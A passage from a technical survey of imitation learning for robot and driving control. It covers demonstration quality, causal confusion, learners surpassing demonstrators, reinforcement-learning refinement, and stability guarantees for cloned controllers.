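
influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

where ℓ is the training loss on z and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses the loss on separate validation recordings as f. This works only if those recordings are good. If they contain the same systematic error as the training data, copying the error lowers the validation loss, so the faulty demonstrations look valuable.

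*ATHENA* (2026) scores demonstrations using the policy's closed-loop performance. The engineer runs the policy several times and counts each success as 1 and each failure as −1. A demonstration gets a high score if giving it more weight would make the policy more likely to repeat the actions from its successful runs and less likely to repeat those from its failures. ATHENA adapts this idea from CUPID, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents as a way to trace failures to particular demonstrations.

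The drawback is that somebody has to run a policy trained on the bad data, which Sojib and colleagues point out can be risky on a real robot. In their tests, average success was 53% with CUPID curation and 58% without curation. They were testing a competitor to their own method and always removed half of the data, so this is weak evidence against influence-based curation in general. But it shows that curation can make a policy worse on human data, as it seemed to in Bedi's simulator.

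Dropping every failed demonstration still doesn't make novices' data as good as experts'. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices and 4 experts operated a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Experts succeeded in 90% of trials. Novices who saw the hand's real shape succeeded in 53% and repeated the task less consistently. Other novices saw the hand as dots, with either all the dots coloured or only those on the thumb and index finger. The second version raised their success to 74%.

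The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One kind of policy observed a three-dimensional image of the scene and the hand's joint positions, and the other observed the positions of the dots and two points on the mug. The table gives the share of test runs in which the policy placed the mug within 400 steps:

| What the operators saw | Policy observes the scene | Policy observes dots |
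|---|---|---|
| Novices: real hand | 48% | 56% |
| Novices: all dots coloured | 54% | 54% |
| Novices: thumb and index coloured | 46% | 57% |
| Experts: real hand | 62% | 70% |

The novices with the highest success rate produced the worst data for one policy and the best novice data for the other. The differences among novice groups are small, each group had only six people, and the two policies also differ in design. Still, a single quality score can't capture a demonstration's value when that value depends on the learner's sensors.

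### When the demonstrator knows more

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses the term *irreducible imitation gap* for the part of the shortfall that no amount of imitation can remove. The gap arises when two situations look identical to the learner but the demonstrator can tell them apart and acts differently in each. It is zero if the demonstrator's action depends only on information the learner also has. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a related condition for cloning to match the demonstrator, which is that no unrecorded factor influences both the demonstrator's action and the outcome. Neither condition holds in the example of the child behind the van.

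Asking for corrections doesn't solve the problem when the demonstrator can see something that the learner's camera images don't show, such as a child behind a parked van. If DAgger collects a thousand more approaches to parked vans and the demonstrator labels about a hundred of them "brake", the learner still can't tell from the images which ones those are. Giving the learner a memory of earlier images can help if they show the child walking towards the van.

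Mammadov and colleagues illustrate the gap with a grid on which the demonstrator sees all neighbouring squares, while the learner sees only three in front of it. The demonstrator can move sideways to the goal without turning. The learner has to turn first to see where it can go, but no demonstration contains such a turn. A learner with poor sensors often does best by looking around, which a demonstrator with good sensors never does.

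Their remedy is to restrict the demonstrator, which in their case is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Two networks translate the demonstrator's and the learner's observations into a common set of numbers, and training makes the two translations of the same situation agree. The demonstrator acts only on these numbers, so it can't learn to depend on details that the learner will never see. An engineer can't retrain a human operator this way, but can show the operator only the images from the learner's camera. That might make the operator slow down beside vans, but it would also make the demonstrations harder to give.

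### Making a teacher imitable

*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026), by the team that came second in the MetaFine robot-manipulation competition, describes several such problems and their repairs. A scripted teacher with access to the simulator's exact state trained a student that had only a camera image, its joint positions and a code for the instruction. The student had no memory, and carried out eight actions before observing again. The team calls a teacher *imitable* if it meets two conditions:

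- it acts the same way in all situations that the student can't tell apart
- its safety margins are larger than the student's errors

The teacher almost always succeeded, but its early demonstrations included pauses that the student couldn't time. In the hardest task, inserting a letter-shaped peg into a slot with about 4 mm of clearance, the teacher held the peg still for 10 to 15 steps before letting go. The teacher knew how long it had waited, but the student didn't, so after holding still for eight steps it saw the same image and held still again. One network failed in all 240 test runs, typically by holding the inserted peg until time ran out. The team cut the teacher's waits to at most three steps and made it release the peg as soon as it was in place.

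The teacher also never made the student's mistakes. It grasped the peg exactly where it planned to, whereas the student grasped it a few millimetres off and then pressed it down beside the slot. The team varied the teacher's grasp by up to 6 mm and staged misaligned attempts followed by recoveries. They left the staged mistakes out of the training loss so the student would learn only the recoveries.

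The teacher's corrections caused a new problem. When the teacher took over from a struggling student, it first rose 2 cm above the grasping height, but in ordinary demonstrations it descended directly. The student learned to hover where the two instructions cancelled out, and this accounted for 48 of the 83 failures in one test. After the team removed the upward movement and added another round of corrections, runs in which the student never grasped the peg fell from 88 to 11 out of 480. One demonstrator can therefore be inconsistent enough to cause the averaging problem, even if every demonstration succeeds.

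These changes raised the competition score for the task from 0.44 to 0.82, with 32% more recordings and the same network. The extra recordings can't explain all of the improvement, because one intermediate version had 6% fewer recordings than its predecessor but succeeded in 61 of 80 local tests, up from 34. But the team often made several changes at once, so the contribution of each is uncertain. All the results come from simulation, and the team found every fault by inspecting failures by hand.

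### Causal confusion

In another task, the teacher always began to push a switch from 4 cm away. The student learned to push 4 cm instead of pushing until it reached the switch, so it missed whenever it started from the wrong height. This is called *causal confusion*, where the student relies on a cue that fits every demonstration but isn't the reason for the teacher's action. Varying the starting distance between 2.5 and 7 cm, shortening the waits and doubling the amount of data together raised success from 439 to 497 out of 500 runs.

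*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) illustrates the problem with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that sees the light can predict most braking from it, since a driver who is braking will probably still be braking a moment later. When the policy is in control, the light comes on only after it brakes, so a policy that relies on the light to decide when to brake does not start braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers also call this the latching problem. Learned rewards can have the same problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which it persisted even when people had compared large numbers of runs.

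The one-number system shows why the recordings can't reveal the problem. The demonstrator halves x at every step, so each action is exactly half the one before. If the learner sees the previous action as well as x, every policy of the form

u(t) = −0.7(1 − w) x(t) + 0.5w u(t−1)

fits the recordings perfectly after the first step, whatever the weight w. With w = 0 the policy is the demonstrator's, and with w = 1 it ignores x altogether. After a disturbance, the deviation contains one part that halves at every step and another that is multiplied by 1.2w, so the system is unstable if w is more than about 0.83. A policy with w = 1 that starts with a previous action of zero never acts at all.

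The standard test is to change the suspected cue while holding everything else fixed. If the policy's action changes and the demonstrator's would not, the policy depends on the wrong cue. In the example, we could keep x at 1 and change the previous action from −1.4 to 0. The demonstrator's action would still be −0.7, but the action of a policy with w = 1 would change from −0.7 to 0. Engineers can also train the policy with and without the cue. If the cue lowers the error on recordings but worsens closed-loop performance, causal confusion is the likely reason.

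*Aero-VPA* (2026) applies the swapping test to a cloned drone policy. On 5,000 held-out frames from the demonstrator, the policy's median error was 0.02 metres per second, but in use it failed all 60 of its missions. When the researchers swapped inputs between frames, they found that the policy was mostly copying its last command, which in the demonstrator's data is typically within about 0.02 metres per second of the correct next one. They then trained a policy without access to the last command, and it copied the measured velocity instead. Removing one misleading cue may therefore only lead the policy to rely on another that carries nearly the same information.

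Diffusion Planner had a similar problem with driving data. Its score fell from 89.19 to 78.65 when it also received its own vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of turn. These inputs are accurate and relevant, but they make it easy to predict that the car will continue its current motion. Randomly hiding some of them during training raised the score only to 82.90.

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, tested whether the extra inputs or the training method causes this loss. They compared cloning with closed-loop training, in which the policy drives in a simulator and earns a reward for staying close to the recorded human trajectory. The table gives scores on the same scale, but for a different set of scenarios:

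| Policy and training | Without own-vehicle data | With own-vehicle data |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, cloning | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, cloning | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Small network, closed-loop training | 78.8 | 90.4 |

The small network's 1.3-point loss under cloning could be due to chance, since the comparison includes no measure of variation between training runs. The 11.6-point gain under closed-loop training is much less likely to be due to chance. Closed-loop training directly penalises the shortcut of continuing the current motion, because a policy that does this soon drifts from the human trajectory and loses reward. Hiding the vehicle's speed from a cloned planner is a workaround for the same shortcut, but it removes information the planner needs to judge stopping distance.

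Better recordings can also break the link between the cue and the action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the fact that engineers can usually choose a demonstration's starting state. They look for inputs that don't affect the demonstrator's first actions and hide those inputs from the learner. On the one-number system, an engineer could start several runs at x = 1 with different numbers in place of the previous action. The demonstrator would choose −0.7 every time, which is compatible only with w = 0. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input the demonstrator uses. They tested it on two small simulated systems whose inputs were already separate quantities. This is much easier than working from a camera image, where the brake light is a few pixels among thousands.

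## How a learner can do better than its demonstrator

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) argue in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* that imitation has a performance ceiling. Without a reward or another correcting signal, the learner reproduces the demonstrator's systematic mistakes along with the skill, though random mistakes can cancel out across recordings. A learner can also outperform its demonstrator by inferring what the demonstrator was trying to do, extrapolating from a ranking of demonstrations, or continuing to learn from the results of its own actions.

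### Averaging out errors

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a learner that outperforms every demonstrator it learned from. They assume that k demonstrators are equally likely to supply the recorded action in any state. With unlimited data, training with log-loss then gives the average of their action probabilities:

π̂(u | x) = (1/k) Σ πᵢ(u | x)

A policy that samples its actions from this mixture in effect picks a demonstrator at random at each step and copies their action. If we score each action separately on a fixed set of states, the policy's score is the average of the demonstrators' scores, so it can't exceed the best one.

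A policy can do better than its demonstrators by choosing their most common action. Zhang and colleagues give each action a probability proportional to exp(π̂(u | x)/τ), where π̂(u | x) is the share of action u in state x and τ is the *temperature*. At τ = 0.1, the policy is about 400 times as likely to choose an action with a share of 0.8 as one with a share of 0.2. A low temperature therefore amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators, and the policy outperforms the best demonstrator exactly when the majority vote would.

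Suppose three demonstrators choose between two actions, and each is right in 80% of states. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of states. If all three make the same mistake in the same states, the majority is right in only 80%, like each of them alone. If each is right in only 40% of states, an independent vote lowers this to 35.2%.

These figures assume that each demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state. If demonstrators instead make occasional slips, and each is right 80% of the time in every state, then the right action is always the most common one, so with enough recordings the vote is always right, even with only one demonstrator.

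Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on written records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. One network saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The networks predicted the next character of the record, without seeing a board or being told the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 networks played at around 1500. The 1000 network was rated about 1450, which is 450 points above the strongest players in its data and gives it an expected score of about 93% against them.

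Lowering the temperature raised this network's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding blunders at a few decisive moments. This is encouraging for control, where accidents also depend on a few states.

The 1500 network did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that 1500 and 2000 players do not differ in this way. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 data did vary less, which left less random error to cancel.

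A majority vote can also remove a correct action because it is rare. In the earlier example of parked vans, the demonstrator brakes beside only one van in ten, because of children that the learner's camera can't see. A policy that takes the most common action therefore never brakes beside a parked van.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this cancelling of independent errors *skill denoising* and adds two other ways a learner can surpass its sources. The paper tests all three with a language model trained on text by simulated writers about fictional people and places. In the denoising test, each of 100 writers knew only 20% of the facts, but the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. The writers' wrong answers were spread over many options, so the right answer was usually still the most common.

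*Skill selection* works when demonstrators supply more data in the situations they handle best. Suppose one driver acts correctly in 90% of snowy situations and 60% of city ones, and another driver's figures are reversed. Over an equal mix, each is right 75% of the time. If each supplies 80% of the recordings in their stronger setting, even a policy that copies the mixture is right 84% of the time. The ceiling that Zhang and colleagues proved doesn't apply because the drivers supply unequal shares of the recordings in each setting. But if each driver supplies 80% of the recordings in their weaker setting, the policy is right only 66% of the time. This could easily happen in dangerous states, since careful drivers rarely get into near-collisions, so most recordings of near-collisions come from careless drivers.

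*Skill generalisation* means combining knowledge from different sources to answer a question that no single source could answer. A controller that did this might learn about ice from one driver and sharp bends from another, then handle an icy bend. Success with fictional facts is weak evidence that this would work on a real road.

### When averaging creates a fault

Steering angles and forces are continuous, so a learner may average them instead of counting votes. This is safe when the demonstrators do roughly the same thing, but not when half of them swerve left round an obstacle and half swerve right. A clear majority for one side may not help either. Suppose the obstacle is 2 metres wide, and 60% of drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and the rest 1.5 metres to the right. The average path is only 0.3 metres left of centre, so a car following it would still hit the obstacle.

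Choosing the more common side avoids this, as long as the car keeps to its choice. If the drivers split almost evenly, a small difference in the camera image could change which side seems more common, and the car might start left and then turn right.

Averaging can create a fault even without an obstacle. Take a machine with two state variables, y and z, and two actions that add directly to them:

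| | Next y | Next z |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstrator | 3z | 0 |
| Second demonstrator | 0 | 3y |
| Average of their actions | 1.5z | 1.5y |

Each of the two demonstrators, acting alone, removes any deviation within two steps. Under the average of their policies, the deviation grows by 50% at every step, and alternating between the demonstrators can multiply it by nine every two steps. A learner therefore has to distinguish errors from different ways of doing the task, so that it averages only the errors.

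### Inferring what the pilot meant to fly

A human pilot who repeats a stunt with a model helicopter flies it a little differently each time, though usually intending the same manoeuvre. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, inferred the intended flight from several imperfect attempts.

Simply averaging the attempts at each moment would not work. If one loop is faster than another, the first helicopter may be at the top while the second is at the bottom, and the average position is in the middle of the loop, where neither flew. Even with the timing corrected, the average may break the laws of the helicopter's motion. Abbeel and colleagues therefore described the intended flight z and the k-th demonstration yₖ by two equations:

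z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

yₖ(j) = z(τₖ(j)) + dₖ(j) + noise

In the first, f is a rough model of the helicopter and b corrects its consistent errors, so the intended flight must be one the helicopter can nearly fly. In the second, τₖ matches moment j of the demonstration to the right moment of the intended flight, and dₖ allows for slow drift in position. The algorithm alternates between aligning the demonstrations in time and estimating the flight that best explains them.

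The procedure for a new manoeuvre was:

1. Fit the rough model to 20 minutes of general flying. One such model served for every manoeuvre.
2. Record about ten demonstrations and keep about five good ones.
3. Infer the intended flight, and use the aligned recordings to fit a more accurate model of each part of it.
4. Choose a cost that penalises deviation from the intended flight, and compute a controller with an extension of LQR to nonlinear machines.
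5. Fly, add the new flight data to the model, and compute the controller again if necessary.

The engineers chose this cost function and found that a fairly wide range of cost functions worked. The demonstrations supplied the target and the model. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), by Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, the pilot's flights had also helped them find the cost function. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) classes the later work as behaviour cloning with a model, while Abbeel and colleagues stress its connection with inverse reinforcement learning.

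The helicopter flew flips, rolls, loops and complete airshows, usually more consistently than the pilot, who agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. On one airshow, adding the helicopter's own flight data reduced the typical position error from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. The team had tried for a long time to write a target by hand for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. Every attempt failed, but the inferred target worked on the first flight.

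The controller flew more accurately than the pilot, but it was not safer. Abbeel and colleagues describe it as nearly as reliable as a human for most manoeuvres, and it had control only while a safety pilot held down a switch.

The method assumes that the pilot's errors vary from one attempt to the next. If the pilot makes the same error every time, the algorithm treats it as intended. It would infer a target of 0.2 instead of zero for the earlier demonstrator who always pushes 0.1 too far. An engineer who knows the true target can correct this, much as Abbeel and colleagues did when they told the algorithm that a flip should stay in one place and a loop should lie in a vertical plane.

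The demonstrator can be a machine. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), it was an LQR controller for a hovering helicopter, computed from a linear approximation that became poor when noise and delay pushed the helicopter far from hover. The learner fit its own model to flight data, computed a controller from that model, and eventually hovered better than the demonstrator. A learner that stopped collecting the demonstrator's flights after the first round was limited by the lack of data.

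### Extrapolating from rankings

People can often tell which of two runs is better even if they can't perform either well. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations that someone has put in order. In terms of cost, the learner looks for a function c for which

P(run A is better than run B) = exp(−c(A)) / (exp(−c(A)) + exp(−c(B)))

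agrees with as many of the rankings as possible. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy with a low value of c, which may be lower than that of any demonstration. On Atari video games, T-REX outperformed its demonstrators, and it tolerated a modest number of wrong rankings.

The one-number system shows when this kind of extrapolation works. The table gives totals for runs from x = 1, with the true cost equal to 0.56 times the squared deviations plus the squared pushes:

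| Gain | Squared deviations | Squared pushes | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.26 | 0.47 | 3.42 |
| 0.4 | 2.78 | 0.44 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 0.49 | 1.59 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.65 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.79 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 2.00 |

Suppose a learner has demonstrations with gains of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, correctly ranked from worst to best. If the learner assumes a cost of the form qx² + u², any q above 0.056 fits this ranking. Depending on q, the best gain ranges from 0.45 to almost 1.2. Gains between 0.5 and 0.97 are better than the best demonstration. But a learner that concludes that only deviations matter will choose 1.2, which costs more than the best demonstration, because it has assumed that higher gains are always better when this held only among demonstrators with low gains.

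The remedy is to add a demonstration that overshoots the best gain. If the learner also has a demonstration with a gain of 1.1, and someone ranks it below the one with 0.5 but above the one with 0.4, the best gain must lie between 0.66 and 0.75. Every gain in that range beats every demonstrator. In a safety-critical task, however, overshooting may mean an accident. If drivers take a bend at 40, 45 and 50 km/h and the faster ones rank higher, the learner can't tell from the recordings whether 60 would be better still or would put the car off the road. Someone would have to take the bend too fast in a simulator to produce the missing example.

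Ranking also takes human effort. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) avoids this with D-REX, which clones a policy, adds increasing amounts of noise to its actions, and ranks the noisier runs as worse. This fails if noise improves the policy. On Simchowitz and colleagues' stable test system, random actions did better over long runs than a cloned network, so D-REX would have ranked the runs in the wrong order. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the same doubt about complex tasks, and adds that a policy optimised for a fixed learned reward may reach states that no demonstration contains. Both objections are sound, although the paper promotes a rival method.

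### Learning from outcomes

Once a cloned policy can do a task reasonably well, reinforcement learning can improve it by making actions that lead to better results more likely. A policy that starts with random actions may almost never succeed, so it has little to learn from. A cloned policy succeeds often enough to avoid this problem, and training on measured results then corrects mistakes that all the demonstrations share.

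In the one-number example with the constant error, the cloned policy is u = −0.7x + c, with c = 0.1. Under this policy, the system settles at x = 2c, where the true cost is 2.4c² per step. Reinforcement learning on this cost reduces c towards zero, whereas more recordings from the same demonstrator would not.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis combine learning from demonstrations with learning from experience. Their method compares the learner's performance with the value of the demonstrator's guidance, and switches to the learner's own experience when that seems more useful. They report returns up to 130% higher than those of a standard deep Q-network. That network learns without demonstrations, so the figure doesn't measure improvement over the demonstrator.

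In robot experiments, *DISCODEMO* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to produce better demonstrations. The tasks were putting a banana in a bowl, stacking cubes, and inserting two kinds of peg. A person recorded 20 demonstrations of each task. In simulation, the learner practised from states near the end of these demonstrations and received a reward only for success. Each time it succeeded in at least nine of its last ten attempts from one starting point, the start moved 16 steps earlier, until the learner could do the whole task. A further reward, which counted only in successful runs, encouraged it to find different solutions.

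This learner knew the exact position of every object. The team therefore used its successful runs to train a second policy that worked from camera images. They trained the same kind of image-based policy on data from other sources, with 3,000 demonstrations from every source except the human one:

| Source of demonstrations | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Time for banana task in simulation |
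|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human demonstrations | 2.2% | 0% | 27.5 s |
| Human demonstrations adapted to new scenes | 39.2% | 23.8% | 21.5 s |
| Learned corrections to a cloned policy | 23.3% | 13.8% | 23.4 s |
| Learned steering of a cloned policy | 27.5% | 17.5% | 16.7 s |
| Reinforcement learning from demonstrated states | 40.3% | 38.8% | 8.4 s |
| The same, with varied solutions | 62.0% | 77.5% | 9.3 s |

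The success rates are averages over the four tasks, and the times are averages over successful runs. However, a trained policy that never succeeded counted as taking the full 30 seconds, which raises the average time for the human demonstrations. Adapting human demonstrations to new scenes, a form of *augmentation*, made the policy succeed more often, but it seems to have carried the people's inefficient movements into the new data. The policy took 21.5 seconds on the banana task, compared with 8.4 seconds for the policy trained on data from reinforcement learning, and could make a needless detour round the banana before grasping it.

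Two of the rows come from methods that start with a cloned policy. One learns a correction to each of the policy's actions, and the other learns to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. Both did poorly here, but this is weak evidence against them because Park and colleagues wrote their own versions of these methods and limited their training to 24 hours. The figures also measure image-based policies trained on the methods' output, not the methods' own policies.

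Even the best policy in the table failed more than one in five of its real-robot attempts, so it was probably faster than the human operators but not more reliable. The real-robot figures come from 20 trials per task. Researchers have also combined imitation and reinforcement learning in driving, and a later section describes the results.

### Safety benefits that the learner gives up

Demonstrators follow many unwritten rules, such as not scraping the arm along the table. A cloned policy picks up some of these rules, but reinforcement learning keeps only those that affect the reward. When Park and colleagues rewarded only success, most successful runs involved too much force or unwanted contact. Only 31% of successful runs on the banana task and 24% on one of the peg tasks passed the safety check. For example, the check rejected a run if unwanted contact exceeded 50 newtons at any moment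 or stayed above 20 newtons for 0.15 seconds.

Adding a penalty for such forces raised the pass rates to 50% and 46%, so about half of the successes were still unacceptable. On the peg task, the penalty reduced unwanted contact by more than two thirds, but it didn't cover movement of the board that held the slot, which rose from 10.5 cm to 13.1 cm on average. Rejecting the bad runs afterwards was more effective. This is possible when the runs only serve as training data, but it can't protect a person whose hand the robot presses on during a run.

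To do better than a safe demonstrator, a policy has to act differently, so it also loses the protection of matching the demonstrator's actions throughout a run. Its new actions may be dangerous. They may also surprise people, who find a robot's movements harder to predict when no person would move that way.

The search also carries risks. Park and colleagues' learner practised for 50 million steps, equivalent to 29 days of continuous movement. Its failures did no harm because they happened in simulation, but the resulting policy can be trusted only if the simulator is accurate.

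Engineers often limit these risks by penalising departures from the cloned policy. In the one-number example, they could add λ(c − 0.1)² to the cost. The best value of c is then 0.1λ/(2.4 + λ), so with λ = 2.4 half of the demonstrator's error remains and the system comes to rest at 0.1. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the demonstrator's safe behaviour but also preserves more of the error that reinforcement learning was supposed to remove.

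## Guarantees for controllers learned from demonstrations

Penalising departures from the demonstrator makes bad behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out. A guarantee is a proof that the controlled machine has a certain property if certain assumptions hold. That property may be less than the engineer needs. For example, the demonstrator who always pushes 0.1 too far brings the one-number system to rest at 0.2 instead of zero. That controller and an exact copy of it can both be proved stable, even though the resting point is wrong. We therefore need to know which property a guarantee establishes, under what assumptions, and whether it still holds when the demonstrator is mistaken.

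### Stability built into the fit

An engineer who knows the dynamics can restrict behaviour cloning to policies that stabilise the machine. *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies* (Havens and Hu, 2021) shows how to do this for a linear machine x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) and a linear policy u = Kx. This is difficult because the set of stabilising policies is not convex. As the previous section showed, the average of two stabilising policies can be unstable, so a search that moves in a straight line between them can pass through unstable policies.

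The usual test for stability takes a weighted squared size of the state, xᵀPx, and asks whether it shrinks at every step. K stabilises the machine exactly when some positive definite P satisfies

P − (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) ≻ 0

where ≻ 0 means "is positive definite". P and K multiply each other, which makes the condition hard to use in a search. A well-known change of variables, Q = P⁻¹ and L = KP⁻¹, turns it into a *linear matrix inequality*:

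[ Q , AQ + BL ; (AQ + BL)ᵀ , Q ] ≻ 0

The semicolon separates the two rows of the matrix, and this Q is unrelated to the cost weights in earlier sections. Q and L enter linearly, so the allowed pairs form a convex set, and a standard solver can find the allowed pair closest to any proposal. The policy is then K = LQ⁻¹. For the one-number system, the condition reduces to |1.2Q + L| < Q, which allows exactly the gains between 0.2 and 2.2.

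Stability alone is a weak promise. If noisy recordings suggest a gain of 0.15, the constraint might raise it to 0.21. The deviation would then take 69 steps to halve, and an error of just over 0.01 in the factor 1.2 could make the system unstable. Havens and Hu therefore offer a stronger condition for a machine that the engineer knows only roughly:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + B₁v(t)

z(t) = C₁x(t) + Du(t), v = Δ(z)

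Here Δ stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as a wrong entry in A, a delay or a nonlinearity. The engineer needs to know only that Δ amplifies signals by at most 1/γ. The policy stabilises the machine for every such Δ if

[ Q , AQ + BL , B₁ , 0 ; · , Q , 0 , QC₁ᵀ + LᵀDᵀ ; · , · , I , 0 ; · , · , · , γ²I ] ≻ 0

where the dots stand for entries that follow from symmetry. Control engineers call this H-infinity robustness. Applied to errors in the factor 1.2, a γ of 2.5 allows gains between 0.6 and 1.8, and the system then stays stable if the factor is wrong by up to 0.4 in either direction. The noisy estimate of 0.15 becomes a little over 0.6. An estimate of 1.5 stays where it is, whereas the Kalman constraint would lower it to just under 1.2.

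Havens and Hu tested both constraints on random systems with four state variables and two controls. When the demonstrator was only narrowly stable, plain fitting frequently returned unstable policies. Fitting with the stability constraint never did, and it reproduced the demonstrator's motion much better than fitting with the Kalman constraint, which pulled the policy towards a cost the demonstrator wasn't minimising. When the demonstrator was an LQR, the Kalman constraint was hard to beat. Each comparison used only ten systems, but the proof matters more for these constraints than the experimental results do.

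The proof depends on A and B but not on the demonstrator, so any K that satisfies the inequality stabilises the model, even if the recordings were random numbers. The proof also ignores limits on the state and the actuator. The one-number system with a gain of 0.7 satisfies the inequality, but it still diverges when it starts at x = 3.6, because the actuator can't deliver the input that the policy commands. Similar inequalities exist for neural-network policies, though Havens and Hu note that these enforce only local stability.

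### Motions that converge to a goal

Roboticists often learn a motion law, dx/dt = f(x), which gives the velocity that the robot's hand should have at each position x. A low-level controller then tracks that velocity. If the learner fits f by least squares alone, the hand may circle for ever or stop short of the goal. To prevent this, the learner can fit f together with a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and require

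∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

at every position except the goal. V then falls throughout the motion, much as a ball loses height when it rolls into a bowl. For a suitable bowl-shaped V, the hand converges to the goal from any starting point, including wherever a push leaves it.

This restricts the motions that the robot can learn. If V is the squared distance to the goal, the hand has to get closer at every moment. Someone writing the letter G moves away from the end of the stroke for part of the way, so the fit has to distort the motion. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes quadratic functions of this sort as conservative. Polynomials and neural networks can represent more complicated motions, but finding a valid V for them is a harder optimisation problem.

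The controller is guaranteed to converge to its goal even if the demonstrations were clumsy, but the goal itself must be right. If the engineer takes the goal from the ends of the recordings and the demonstrator always stopped 2 cm short, the robot will stop 2 cm short too. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that the hand will avoid obstacles, arrive within a set time, or move only at velocities the motors can produce.

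### Copying a controller that has its own proof

When the demonstrator is an algorithm, it may come with a proof of safety, which the engineer must then extend to the copy. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) do this for model predictive control in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. They first choose a maximum error η, then design the original controller to work even when every action is off by up to η. If the actions of the network trained to copy it never differ from the original's by more than η, the original's proof also covers the network.

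To tolerate the error, the original controller must plan with margins. Suppose that η is 0.05 in the one-number system. The original may then command a push of at most 0.65, so that the copy never commands more than the actuator's limit of 0.7. The copy might deliver only 0.6, so, as with noise injection, it is guaranteed to hold the system only between −3 and 3. The plan also needs a margin around its predicted path. With the demonstrator's feedback, the real state can differ from the plan by up to 0.05 after one step, 0.075 after two and 0.0875 after three, but never by more than 0.1. The planner tightens the constraints by these amounts, so at each step the plan must stay at least that step's margin away from the breaking point of 4.

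Hertneck and colleagues applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, whose controller adjusts the coolant flow. They chose η = 0.0051 for a flow that can range from 0 to 2. They computed the original controller's action in 1.6 million states and trained a network with three small hidden layers on the results. The network took 3 milliseconds to compute an action, while the original controller took 0.71 seconds on average, which is longer than the reactor model's time step of 0.1 seconds.

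The approach is practical only if the error tolerance is large enough for a network to meet. An earlier robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on the same reactor, which no network could achieve.

Training doesn't ensure that the network stays within η of the original controller, so Hertneck and colleagues checked this by sampling. They simulated the network from random starting states and computed the original controller's action at every state along the way. A run passed if the two actions never differed by more than η before the system reached a small region around the target, where a separate proof covers a simple controller. Of 34,980 runs, 99.87% passed. The researchers concluded, with 99% confidence, that the network is stable and satisfies the constraints from at least 99% of starting states. The roughly 45 runs that failed may still have been safe, because a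 copying error above η only means that the proof doesn't apply.

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, applied the method to a real robot arm that follows a moving target while avoiding obstacles. No model of a real arm is exact, so their original controller also tolerates a mismatch between the model and the arm, up to a bound that the engineer must know. Their check on the network also accounts for this mismatch. The network was about a hundred times faster than the original controller.

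When a controller is learned from another controller, its guarantee depends completely on the original. If the original has the wrong constraints, a faithful copy will have them too. But engineers can inspect the original's proof, which they can't do with a human demonstrator, and they can use the original to compute the right action in millions of states.

### What failure-free runs can support

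If a policy fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 this chance falls to 5% after 2,995 runs. After that many runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a policy with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. A single failure raises the number of runs needed considerably:

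| Claimed failure rate, at 95% confidence | Runs needed, no failures | Runs needed, one failure | Runs needed by Hoeffding's inequality, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | about 18,400 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 1.8 million |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | about 1.8 trillion |

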